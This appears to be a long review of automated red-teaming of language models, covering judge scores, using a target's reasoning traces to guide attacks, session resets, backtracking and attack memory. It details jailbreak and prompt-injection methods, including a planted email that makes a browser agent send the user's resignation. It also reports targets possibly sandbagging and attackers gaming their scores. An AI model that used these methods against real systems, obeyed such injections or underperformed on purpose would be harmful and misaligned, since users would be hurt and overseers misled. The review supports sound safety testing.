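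Judge scores had the same problem. Shi and colleagues first had a model grade the target's responses, as in the original TAP, but the judge had trouble ranking them. The target would often prepare the right email but leave the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the data should have been, and it wasn't clear whether such a response was close to success or a dead end. They used edit distance instead, which is the number of character changes needed to turn the target's output into the desired call.

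### Does a higher judge score mean the attacker is closer?

Many attack loops use these scores to guide the search. *Red-TTT* (2026), for example, trains its attacker during the search on the probability that a classifier assigns to a harmful reply, to tell candidates apart before any crosses the pass mark. This is reasonable only if candidates with higher scores are more likely to lead to a success.

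*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from its own attack, R³, to measure how well a judge's risk score at one turn predicts success at a later turn. R³ works through a conversation of several turns and keeps a separate memory for the attacker. After each reply, the judge gives a risk score from 0 to 100, a verdict on whether the reply completed the task, and a short explanation.

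The score predicted later success poorly. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a turn followed by a later success has a higher score than a turn with no success after it. A perfect predictor would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would have 0.5. On HarmBench the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the target, and on Crescendo Tasks, which has only 15 tasks, it was about 0.5. Nearly all the useful information was at the bottom of the scale. On HarmBench, leaving the 0–20 band made later success two to five times as likely, but further increases in the score added little. For most combinations of target and benchmark, a turn in the 80–100 band had a lower chance of later success than the average run.

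The score therefore shows whether the target has begun to engage with the task, but not how close the attack is to succeeding. This may be partly because the scoring rules measure how much harmful material a reply exposes, rather than whether the reply does what the attacker asked. In one run, the judge declared success at a risk score of 35.

R³ nevertheless treats the score as a measure of progress. It accepts a turn only if the score beats the highest one accepted so far, and otherwise it removes the exchange from the target's session and tries again. Suppose the third reply scores 85 (an invented number) without completing the task. The next attempt takes a different approach and scores 60. It might have been the start of a better route, but the program deletes it. Even another 85 would be deleted, because a turn now needs at least 86, which leaves little room on the scale. The run keeps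 returning to the same point in the conversation until it has used up its ten retries, after which the program accepts turns whatever their score.

Runs that got stuck in the top band later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose scores peaked between 40 and 60. The acceptance rule explains why the high-scoring runs stall, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Runs that peaked between 40 and 60 also spent almost all their remaining budget without beating their best score. The program also checks for success before it compares scores, so a stalled run can still succeed with a single good message. Perhaps some tasks are harder to complete because they tend to produce replies that are alarming but don't do what the task requires.

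Novikova and colleagues propose two fixes but have tested neither. The program could reject a turn only when its score falls back into the lowest band, since that is the only thing the score was shown to detect. Alternatively, it could cap or reset the score to beat once a run reaches the top band, which would let stalled runs continue but leave the rule unchanged for all other runs.

These findings come from tests on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a single judge that gave both the score and the verdict in one answer. A judge with different scoring rules might rank partial successes better, but the usual way of validating a judge wouldn't reveal whether it does. *RedDarwin* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 on which only 5 counts as success, and two people who checked 100 replies agreed with the judge's success labels on 95% and 96% of them. That is good support for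 the pass mark, but it doesn't show that a prompt scoring 4 is a better starting point than one scoring 2.

### Raising the score without causing the failure

A search that selects for a score will find whatever improves it, including things nobody intended. For example, a loss based on an agreeable opening can be low even if the rest of the reply doesn't help the attacker. *AdvPrefix* (2024) examines GCG, the gradient-based attack, which minimises this kind of loss. Prompts with a lower loss avoided outright refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed because the replies were incomplete or didn't do what was asked.

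Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker learn a trick of this kind. Against one defence, it had to make the target output a particular phrase, and its score depended on how likely the target was to do so. The attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which makes a language model likely to echo it. This exploited a known tendency of language models and showed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

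The attacker can also leave out the hard part of the task. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes this problem at a bank, where the attacker has to hide a given piece of personal data from a detector. If the attacker omits the data, the detector finds nothing and appears to have failed. The bank's loop gives credit only if the attack contains the data.

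Its judge made a different mistake by rewarding failures other than the one the attack was meant to cause. For example, if the goal is a cake recipe and the reply reveals someone's phone number instead, the attack hasn't reached its goal. The bank's researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes for doubtful-looking reasons. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved the chosen goal. Because the researchers selected suspicious cases, the number doesn't show how common the error is.

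Switching to pass/fail wouldn't have prevented this, since the verdicts were wrong as well as the scores. It would also have given the attacker less information. The bank's attacker learns by comparing 12 attempts at the same goal, so it learns nothing if all 12 get the same mark. Adding a second check is more promising. A different model, given the text of the policy that the attack was supposed to break, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes but accepted the other 51.

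## How much does it help the attacker to see the target's reasoning?

A judge score may show the attacker that an attempt came close, but not why it failed. The target's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out its answer, sometimes shows why. For example, if the target responds to the web page containing an instruction to answer in rhyme with an ordinary prose summary, the judge's verdict is the same whatever the cause. The trace might show that the target read only the top half of the page, that it noticed the instruction but decided a web page has no authority over its style, or that it was about to comply but stopped because of its developer's 30-word limit.

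Each cause calls for a different change. If the target never reached the instruction, the attacker should move it up the page. If the target read it and rejected it, the attacker has to change the wording. If the word limit was the obstacle, the attacker can ask for a single couplet. *SecPO* (2026) describes a loop whose critic sorts failed injections in a similar way, for example by distinguishing a target that recognised the manipulation from one that showed an intention to comply but didn't carry it out.

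The attacker also writes reasoning, which is easy to confuse with the target's. PAIR's "improvement" field, for example, holds the attacker's guess about why the last prompt failed. For each attempt, the attack history in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) stores what the attacker could observe of the target's behaviour separately from the attacker's analysis of it. The analysis contains no new information about the target, however long it is.

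### Who should diagnose the failure, and who should write the next attempt?

In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, published in October 2026, Mintong Kang and colleagues split the attacker's work between a critic, which diagnoses why an attempt failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. The target's own session or a separate one can fill either role. They compared three arrangements: both roles outside the target's session, the target as critic only, and the target in both roles. They didn't test the fourth, an outside critic with the target as proposer.

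When the target is used only as a critic, the usual loop changes after a failed attempt. The program keeps the target's session open and asks the target where the attack failed, which instruction, constraint or observation was responsible, and what would have to change. The attacker uses this diagnosis and the history of earlier attempts to write a new attack.

The tasks came from a benchmark in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), built from simulated copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its judges are programs that check the final state of the simulation, for instance whether a payment went through. Kang and colleagues used four of the benchmark's 14 domains: telecoms, office workflow, customer records and coding. Some attacks are direct, meaning that the user asks for something harmful, and the others are indirect prompt injections.

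The main targets were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 ran in two harnesses (software that turns a model into an agent), OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw. Within each comparison, the same model filled every role, so the differences can't be due to a stronger critic or attacker. The attack success rates (ASR) below are shares of tasks. For indirect attacks on a single target, the last column is calculated from the published drops.

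| Target and kind of attack | Both roles outside | Target as critic only | Target in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (Agents SDK), direct | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenClaw), direct | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (Agents SDK), indirect | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenClaw), indirect | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |
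| Overall | 57.3% | 63.2% | 46.2% |

Using the target as critic raised the success rate in all six rows, by 7.4 points overall for indirect attacks and 2.9 for direct ones. Kang and colleagues expected the larger gain for indirect attacks, since these can fail because of a tool result or document that an outside critic may know little about. Letting the target also write the attacks lowered the success rate by 17 points overall. But in the indirect attacks on Gemini, using the target in both roles worked much better than using two outside sessions.

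Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-5.5 with a selected subset of tasks. Using the target only as the critic again did best in all four combinations of harness and attack, beating two outside sessions by 5.0 to 11.3 points. Only first place stayed the same, although they describe the whole ordering as unchanged. In three of the four combinations, GPT-5.5 in both roles beat two outside sessions, for example by 62.3% to 57.4% for direct attacks in OpenClaw.

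### Taking the reasoning away

The target's session contains its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and observations. To find out how much the reasoning contributes, Kang and colleagues removed only the reasoning from the session and asked for the diagnosis as before. A separate attacker still wrote the next attempt.

| Target | Attack | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
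| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | Indirect | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | Direct | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 (Agents SDK) | Indirect | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (Agents SDK) | Direct | 65% | 71% |

The gains from seeing the target's reasoning range from 6 to 17 points, and the two for Opus 4.7 are large relative to its starting scores. This is the most direct evidence available that a target's reasoning helps an attacker, though it covers only the reasoning that these systems expose. The scores aren't comparable with the main results. With full reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 82% and 71% here but 66.1% and 85.5% in the main comparison, so the tasks or settings must have differed.

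### Why targets write poor attacks against themselves

How much the attacker gains from seeing the target's reasoning depends partly on refusals. When the target wrote the attacks, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and the share of individual steps with one rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. In this setup, a target that has just explained which rule blocked a harmful request must then find a way around that rule, while able to see both the rule and the harmful goal.

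The averages combine three very different patterns. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw went from refusing almost no tasks to refusing 84.0%, which could easily account for its drop in success. Gemini refused 71% to 80% of tasks under every arrangement, so its refusals can't be a reaction to the proposer's role. GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate fell by 24.9 points for direct attacks and 22.0 for indirect ones.

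Kang and colleagues say this last pattern is consistent with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The target accepts the job and then returns an attack that leaves out what its own diagnosis recommended. They rightly do not infer a motive, since writing attacks may simply be harder in a session full of customer-service instructions. Whatever the cause, a tester who let the target attack itself would get a low success rate and might mistake it for robustness.

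### What the comparison leaves open

The size of the critic's advantage is much less certain than its direction. The appendix to Kang and colleagues' paper lists the details that a complete report should include, among them the number of tasks, the attack budget, the number of runs and what the outside critic received, but doesn't supply them. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 450 direct and 588 indirect tasks across the four domains, but Kang and colleagues don't confirm that they used them all. The missing budget matters because the success rate climbs quickly at first. In Chen and colleagues' tests on customer records, it rose from about 37% at the first iteration to over 85% within three.

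The detailed results also contain errors. The tables for telecoms and workflow are identical. The table labelled as customer records is probably mislabelled, because it uses the nine risk categories that Chen and colleagues defined for workflow. In that table, the simple average for direct attacks across categories and targets falls from 54% to 53% when the target becomes the critic, but the gains reported in the text are 8.5 points for customer records and 22.3 for workflow.

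Some before-and-after pairs don't cover the same number of tasks. One headline result is a rise from 25.0% to 65.2% in indirect attacks on Gemini. The 65.2% fits 15 successes in 23 tasks, and the GPT-5.1 results in the same row also fit a total of 23, but no number of successes in 23 gives 25.0%. The GPT-5.1 comparisons are better evidence because their totals mostly match. They show gains of 4.6 to 10.6 points.

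Even with perfect tables, the design also couldn't show whether the critic has to be inside the target's session. The target as critic is inside the session, but it may also see more than the outside critic does. The baseline, Chen and colleagues' loop, gives its outside critic the target's trajectory, but Kang and colleagues don't specify whether this included the reasoning. The ablation shows that reasoning helps a critic inside the session. A further test would have to give an outside critic the complete trace and compare it with the target as critic.

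The proposer comparison has a similar gap. The outside attacker has instructions written for attacking and a record of earlier candidates, outcomes and diagnoses, but the paper describes no such record for the target when it proposes. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from the missing record rather than from reluctance.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a testing loop in which an outside attacker reads the target's complete trace. The target is the Atlas browser's agent, which views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections.

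The attacker can test an injection before submitting it. Partway through its own reasoning, it writes a candidate and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered that text on a page or in an email, then returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker reads these, revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. The attacker's reasoning trace therefore contains the whole search, including the target's reasoning as evidence.

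A verdict alone would be particularly unhelpful for this target, because OpenAI was looking for failures that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps. In its published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. If an attempt like this fails at step 40, the trace shows what the agent was doing at that step, while a verdict would tell the attacker only that the attempt had failed.

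OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and the company retrained the agent against attacks of this kind. It gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker that couldn't see the traces. The attacker also had special training and a lot of computation, so the account shows that a leading developer considers traces worth using but doesn't show how much they help.

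### Does it matter that outsiders never see these traces?

The threat model of the Atlas test looks unrealistic because OpenAI doesn't disclose the agent's reasoning traces to outside users. A criminal who plants an email can't read why the agent ignored it.

OpenAI defends giving the attacker access to the target's reasoning traces as an "asymmetric advantage" that raises the odds of finding an attack before outsiders do. The argument is sound when the purpose of the search is to find and fix failures. The attacker needs the trace to discover the malicious email, but anyone can send that email afterwards. If it works on the ordinary product, it is a real vulnerability regardless of how the tester found it.

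The reply doesn't work for measurement, because success with the traces is poor evidence of what an outsider could do. A tester who wants both answers can run the search with and without the traces and report the results separately.

Outsiders can also see some of what insiders see. Wang and colleagues point out that the software of many agents is open source, so an attacker can build a close copy and watch it step by step. Some commercial agents, such as Claude Code, show users their tool calls and short summaries of what they are doing. Wang and colleagues' attacker, PIMiner, uses this kind of access to learn strategies from the target's output at every step. It then attacks new targets with access only to the final output and whether the attack worked.

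With at most about ten queries per task, PIMiner succeeded on 61.9% of 21 test tasks against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results don't isolate the value of the extra access during training, but they show that an attacker can learn with more access than it has during the attack. Hidden reasoning can also leak, and Anthropic's Anvil, mentioned earlier, found one such case.

### Can the attacker believe what it reads?

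A trace or explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that followed the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An attacker that reads the target's reasoning can be misled by the same kind of omission. For example, the target may reject an email because of its odd sender address but write only about company policy.

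Models that reason at length do better than others on such tests, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even they are not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a tester can't check it once and rely on it for every target.

Even a faithful trace can be hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace mattered. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and measured the share of runs that reached the same final answer. They counted a step as consequential if adding it changed that share by more than ten percentage points, with high confidence. In one geometry problem, two steps both began with a remark that the model might have made an error.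 One had no effect, and the other raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Fewer than 3% of the reasoning steps were consequential, and other models had trouble identifying them from the text. Models trained to find them did fairly well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. This is discouraging for an attacker, because the target has usually got things right when an attack fails. The comparison is loose, though, because the traces came from small Qwen models, mostly solving maths problems, and a refusal may be easier to follow than a proof.

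There is better news in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (a different Kang). They asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts a model's response correctly 80% of the time without the model's explanation and 85% with it (invented numbers), the explanation reduces the observer's error rate by 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. An attacker's task is similar, since each new attempt is a small variation on the last and the attacker needs to predict the target's response.

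They also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. This fits the finding that targets critique their own failures well, but suggests that the advantage is real but modest. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. An attacker that follows such an explanation will probably waste its next attempt.

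The target's diagnosis of what went wrong is also more trustworthy than its advice on what to change, and Kang and colleagues ask for both. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to edit an input so that their own prediction would flip. When the models could edit freely, the edits nearly always worked but changed much more than necessary. When they were asked for the smallest change that would work, success on one dataset fell from 97% to 36%.

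Both kinds of error would hinder an attack on the email sorter. If the attacker asks what would make the target label the email "routine", the target might suggest deleting the stopped payments, which would change the label but defeat the purpose of the test. If asked for a smaller change, it might suggest removing the word "urgent", which was not enough in the worked example.

Larger models seem to be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that each doubling in size raised the share of successful edits by 12 percentage points. Keeping the original prediction in the same conversation gave the best results in 12 of 20 settings, which supports asking the target before its session closes. Asking the model to name its reasons first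 made the edits look more sensible to people but less likely to work.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with no reason to mislead anyone. A target may have a reason, since its explanations help someone attack it, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues leave open whether explanations stay faithful when a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that explanations can also change from one run to the next, so a tester should ask for more than one before accepting a diagnosis.

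The attacker can tolerate much of this unreliability because it tests each diagnosis by acting on it. If the target's reasoning attributes a failure to the word limit and a single couplet fails too, the attacker has lost one attempt and can drop that explanation. A developer who rewrites a safeguard based on the same trace won't learn that the diagnosis was wrong until somebody runs the attack again.

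## Why reset the target's session but keep the attacker's memory?

The attacker can learn from its diagnosis of a failed attempt only if it still has that diagnosis when it writes the next attempt. But the target may answer the next attempt more cautiously if the failed one is still in its session. Many attack loops therefore keep a full history for the attacker and a shorter one for the target.

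Suppose a museum's chatbot is instructed not to reveal the answers to a children's quiz. The attacker asks for an answer outright, and the target refuses. The attacker then asks for a hint and gets one. In its third message, the attacker asks the target to confirm a guess, and the target refuses again. The design of the loop determines how much of this conversation the target receives with the fourth message.

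| Arrangement | What the target sees besides the fourth message | What the attacker remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset (PAIR, TAP) | Nothing | All three attempts |
| Continuing conversation (GOAT) | All three exchanges, including both refusals | All three exchanges and its own notes |
| Backtracking (R³) | Only the exchange about the hint | All three attempts, and why two of them failed |

### A conversation that continues

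Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, chose a continuing conversation because ordinary users rarely polish a single prompt and instead try several ways of asking in the same chat. At each turn, GOAT's attacker writes an observation on the target's last reply, a thought about the conversation's progress towards the goal, a strategy drawn from seven known techniques, and a reply, which is the only part the program sends to the target. In the museum example, the attacker might observe that the target gives hints but won't confirm guesses, reflect that a detailed enough hint is as good as an answer, decide to put the question inside a story, and write the message.

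GOAT needs no judge during the conversation, because the attacker assesses its own progress. Pavlova and colleagues stopped each conversation after five turns to fit the smallest context window among their targets, and held ten conversations about each of 100 harmful behaviours. At least one of the ten produced an unsafe reply for 97% of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and for 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. These rates are for up to 50 target queries per behaviour, and both models are long out of date.

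Crescendo, another attack from 2024, starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. When the target refuses, the program removes that exchange from the conversation and the attacker tries something else. As Novikova and colleagues point out, Crescendo's attacker reads the same shortened conversation as the target, so the attacker also loses the record of the failed attempt.

### Earlier refusals affect later answers

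The first reason for a reset is that a refusal in the session can make the next refusal more likely. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM came closest to testing this directly in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (2025). They had four models attack copies of themselves with 100 harmful questions. A judge rated the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and they kept the highest rating from five tries at each question. For two tactics that open with the harmful question itself and let the attacker read all the earlier replies, the average was 1.84 with a reset before every try and 1.52 in a continuing conversation. The reset did better on all four models, though these were older models (Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral) and both averages are near the harmless end of the scale.

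Much of the damage seems to come from opening with a question that the target refuses. When the attacker could open with something innocuous, the average rose from 1.52 to 1.74. The best tactic averaged 2.07. At each turn, the attacker tried five alternative messages and kept only the one that drew the most harmful reply. It dropped the other four from the target's conversation history, so this is a kind of backtracking, but it takes 25 target queries instead of five.

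Newer models show some sign of the same effect. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran a pilot of 15 conversations, each up to ten rounds long, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded, all in the first two rounds, and the other conversations settled into refusals by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues suggest that the targets recognise persistent pressure and become firmer. That may be right, but the pilot ran each goal only once per model and never reset the target for comparison, so the goals still unmet after round two may just have been the hard ones.

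A session's history can also help the attacker. Perez and colleagues found that one offensive reply tended to lead to more, and Crescendo depends on earlier harmless answers to make the next request look natural. A full reset discards these useful replies along with the refusals, while backtracking removes only the failed exchange.

### Attempts from the same state are comparable

Second, resetting the target's session makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. If the museum's chatbot gives away the answer at the fourth message of a continuing conversation, the cause may be the wording of that message, the earlier hint, or the repeated requests. To reproduce the failure, a tester has to replay the whole conversation in order. If the session is fully reset before each message, the tester only has to send the fourth message again.

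Petri is a set of open-source alignment tests in which an auditor model probes a target model for behaviour such as deception. The stated purpose of its rollback feature is also comparison. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that rollback returns the target's conversation to an earlier checkpoint while the auditor keeps everything it saw on the abandoned branch, so the auditor can try several approaches from the same point and compare the replies. Rollback is on by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

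A target reset to the same state can still give different answers to the same prompt, because a model's word choice is partly random. Novikova and colleagues note that even fixing the random seed on a commercial service doesn't guarantee identical output. A reset therefore rules out the session's history as the cause of a difference between two attempts, but it doesn't rule out chance.

### An agent's files and accounts need resetting too

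With a chatbot, resetting the session means clearing the conversation. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, and those changes remain after the conversation is cleared. Suppose the attacker wants an email agent to file an invoice under "Holidays", and the judge checks whether the invoice is in that folder. If one run succeeds and nobody moves the invoice back, the judge will report a success at the first attempt of the next run, whatever the agent does. If an early attempt leads the agent to delete the invoice, every later attempt will fail.

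The tester therefore has to restore the files, mailboxes, account settings and permissions that the agent can change. Backtracking is harder because deleting the latest exchange doesn't unsend an email, so the program needs a snapshot of the whole environment at each point it may return to.

The agent's reply won't show what needs restoring. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that a reply that seems to comply doesn't prove the agent took the action, and may leave out effects elsewhere in the environment. *SIR* (2026), a method for testing agents that operate a computer, defines each task by the user's instruction, the attacker's goal and the initial environment. It uses programs that inspect the environment's final state to decide whether the attack worked.

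*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker two reset tools. One starts a new conversation and returns the target's workspace to its initial state, and the other restores an earlier checkpoint. The attacker keeps what it learned on abandoned branches, while each saved transcript follows a single path through the target's session. In some environments, the agent's commands really run in isolated containers. In others, a language model generates the tool responses, which is cheaper, but the responses can contradict earlier events in long sessions.

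With a budget of 30 target queries per goal, this attacker succeeded on half of 100 harmful goals against Beam, Reflection AI's model. PAIR needed a budget of 131 to do as well. The result shows that an attacker with these tools can search efficiently, but not how much the resets contributed, because the attacker could also choose among many tactics and, in some settings, alter tool results.

### R³: the target forgets and the attacker remembers

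Novikova and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tested the two halves of this arrangement separately. Their attack, R³ (October 2026), is named after its three operations: reject, remember and retry. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker reads the goal, the round number and a short summary called the state. It doesn't read the conversation. It then writes the next message.
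2. The target replies, with the conversation so far in view.
3. The judge gives its verdict, risk score and explanation. A success ends the run. Otherwise, if the score sets no new high, the program removes the exchange from the target's conversation.
4. Whether or not the program removed the exchange, another model rewrites the state to include it, and the attacker tries again.

The state is a bulleted list that covers progress towards the task, what the target has disclosed, how many times it has refused and why, which strategies worked or failed, and which directions are still open. It contains no verbatim dialogue and is limited to 1,024 tokens, so the attacker's input stays about the same size however long the run lasts.

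Removing an exchange requires no special access. With the programming interfaces that R³ uses, the user's software sends the whole conversation with each new message, so it can leave out an earlier exchange. A run may contain up to ten accepted turns and ten rejections, for a maximum of 20 target queries.

Novikova and colleagues compared R³ with GOAT, Crescendo and ActorAttack, which plans its chain of questions in advance. They limited every method to 20 queries per run. The attackers were a small and a large Mistral model, and the targets were all models from 2024. The results below are for the large attacker on 90 harmful tasks from HarmBench. ASR@5 is the share of tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded.

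| Target | ActorAttack | GOAT | Crescendo | R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.1% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 16.7% |

R³ with the small attacker beat all three baselines with the large attacker on every target in this test. Novikova and colleagues conclude that what the attacker knows matters more than how capable it is. Results were mixed on the much smaller Crescendo Tasks benchmark, where R³ with the small attacker succeeded on 26.7% of tasks against GPT-4o and GOAT with the large attacker succeeded on 40.0%.

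The baselines may also be unnecessarily weak here. GOAT succeeded on 2.2% of tasks against Llama 3 8B, but Pavlova and colleagues reported 97% against the next version of the same model. They used different tasks, a different judge and twice as many conversations, and their attacker was a model trained to help with any request. The attacker here was a Mistral model that sometimes refuses to write attacks, which would lower any method's success rate and may not affect all methods equally.

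### Taking R³ apart

The ablation is more informative because it holds the attacker and the judge fixed. Novikova and colleagues ran four versions of R³ with the large attacker.

| Version | Target forgets failed turns | Attacker remembers failed turns | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | Yes | Yes, in the state | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Transcript and judge's explanations instead of the state | Yes | Yes, through the explanations | 48.3% | 6,277 |
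| Transcript only | Yes | No | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| No rejection | No | Yes, in the state | 35.6% | 6,201 |

R³ loses about 15 points if either the target's session reset or the attacker's memory of failed attempts is removed. In the museum example, an attacker with no memory of the refused guess may well ask the target to confirm another guess. Remembering the refusal lets the attacker avoid this, but if the refusal is still in the conversation, the target may already be more likely to refuse again.

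The form of the memory seems to matter much less. The state beat the judge's explanations by only 2.8 points. Each percentage is the average of two tests, one on GPT-4o with 90 tasks and the other on Llama 3 8B with 15. One task in the smaller test is worth 3.3 points of the average, so a single different outcome there could reverse the order. A single outcome couldn't explain the 15-point losses, although Novikova and colleagues don't report how those losses divide between the two tests. Their discussion puts the effect of memory at 20 points, but their table gives 15.

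They also attribute most of R³'s advantage to memory, but memory accounts for only 15 of the 34 points between Crescendo and the full R³. On the same two tests, Crescendo with the large attacker averages 16.7%, while R³ without memory reaches 36.1%. These two methods are very similar, since both remove exchanges from the target's conversation and the attacker's alike. The other 19 points may come from the rule for removing turns or from the judge's instructions, which both differ between the methods. Crescendo removes only refusals, whereas R³ removes any turn that fails to raise the score.

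The program rejected 49% to 50% of all attempts, and only 15% to 21% of those rejections led directly to an accepted turn. Between 68% and 94% of the runs that lasted more than one turn used up all ten rejections. The earlier analysis of R³'s scores showed that the risk score predicts later success poorly, so the main benefit of a rejected attempt is probably what the attacker learns from it.

### The benefit depends on the target

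*PLAGUE* (2025) separates the two histories in a similar way and was tested on stronger models. When a reply scores too low, the program removes the exchange from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's. The experiments start from GOAT and add one component at a time. The figures below are the share of 200 HarmBench goals for which at least one of two runs succeeded, with at most six target queries per run.

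| Version | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| With backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| With a scorer's feedback as well | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| With a plan made in advance as well | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| With strategies from earlier goals as well | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Backtracking added 10.6 points on Opus 4.1 but only 2.5 on o3. The scorer's feedback, which tells the attacker what was wrong with its last message, added about one point on Opus 4.1 and 12 on o3. Plausibly, earlier refusals affect Opus 4.1's later answers more, while better-informed messages work better on o3. Each component was added to the previous ones, so a different order might have given different gains.

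There is also some evidence that memory matters little. Before these tests, PLAGUE compared GOAT with and without the attacker's history of the conversation and found a negligible difference, so it left the history out to save money. In a conversation of five or six turns there may be little worth remembering, and GOAT's attacker can still respond to the target's latest reply. R³'s runs are up to 20 queries long, and half of those attempts are removed from the target's conversation, so an attacker without memory would lose much more information.

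### Memory that lasts from one goal to the next

PAIR, GOAT and R³ all start each new goal with an empty memory. An attacker that keeps what it has learned can avoid rediscovering the same technique for every goal. PLAGUE saves each successful plan, indexed by goal. For a new goal, it retrieves up to two plans from sufficiently similar goals and shows them to the attacker as examples. Adding these examples (the last row of the table above) gained eight points on o3 but less than one on Opus 4.1.

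A growing library accumulates techniques that worked once by luck or have stopped working. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoAttack, a program designed to manage this problem. Each entry in its memory is a named technique with a template, a reason why it should work, and a record of its results. New techniques start on probation. The program promotes those that do well, retires those that decline, and occasionally retries a retired one in case it has become useful again.

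To choose techniques, the program uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance reliable options against little-tested ones. For each technique, it draws one random number for the chance of making progress and another for the chance of complete success, and combines them:

U = w₁ × θ(progress) + w₂ × θ(success), where each θ is a draw from a Beta(α, β) distribution.

α grows with good results and β with bad ones, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The program then adjusts U for how well the technique fits the current situation and shows the attacker the highest-ranked techniques.

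The draws give new techniques a chance. As an example with invented numbers, covering only one of the two draws, suppose one technique has worked eight times in ten and another once in two. If α and β both start at 1, the first technique has a Beta(9, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.75, and the second has a Beta(2, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.5. The second distribution is much more spread out, so it produces the higher draw about 18% of the time. If the second technique keeps failing, its distribution narrows around a low value and the program rarely picks it.

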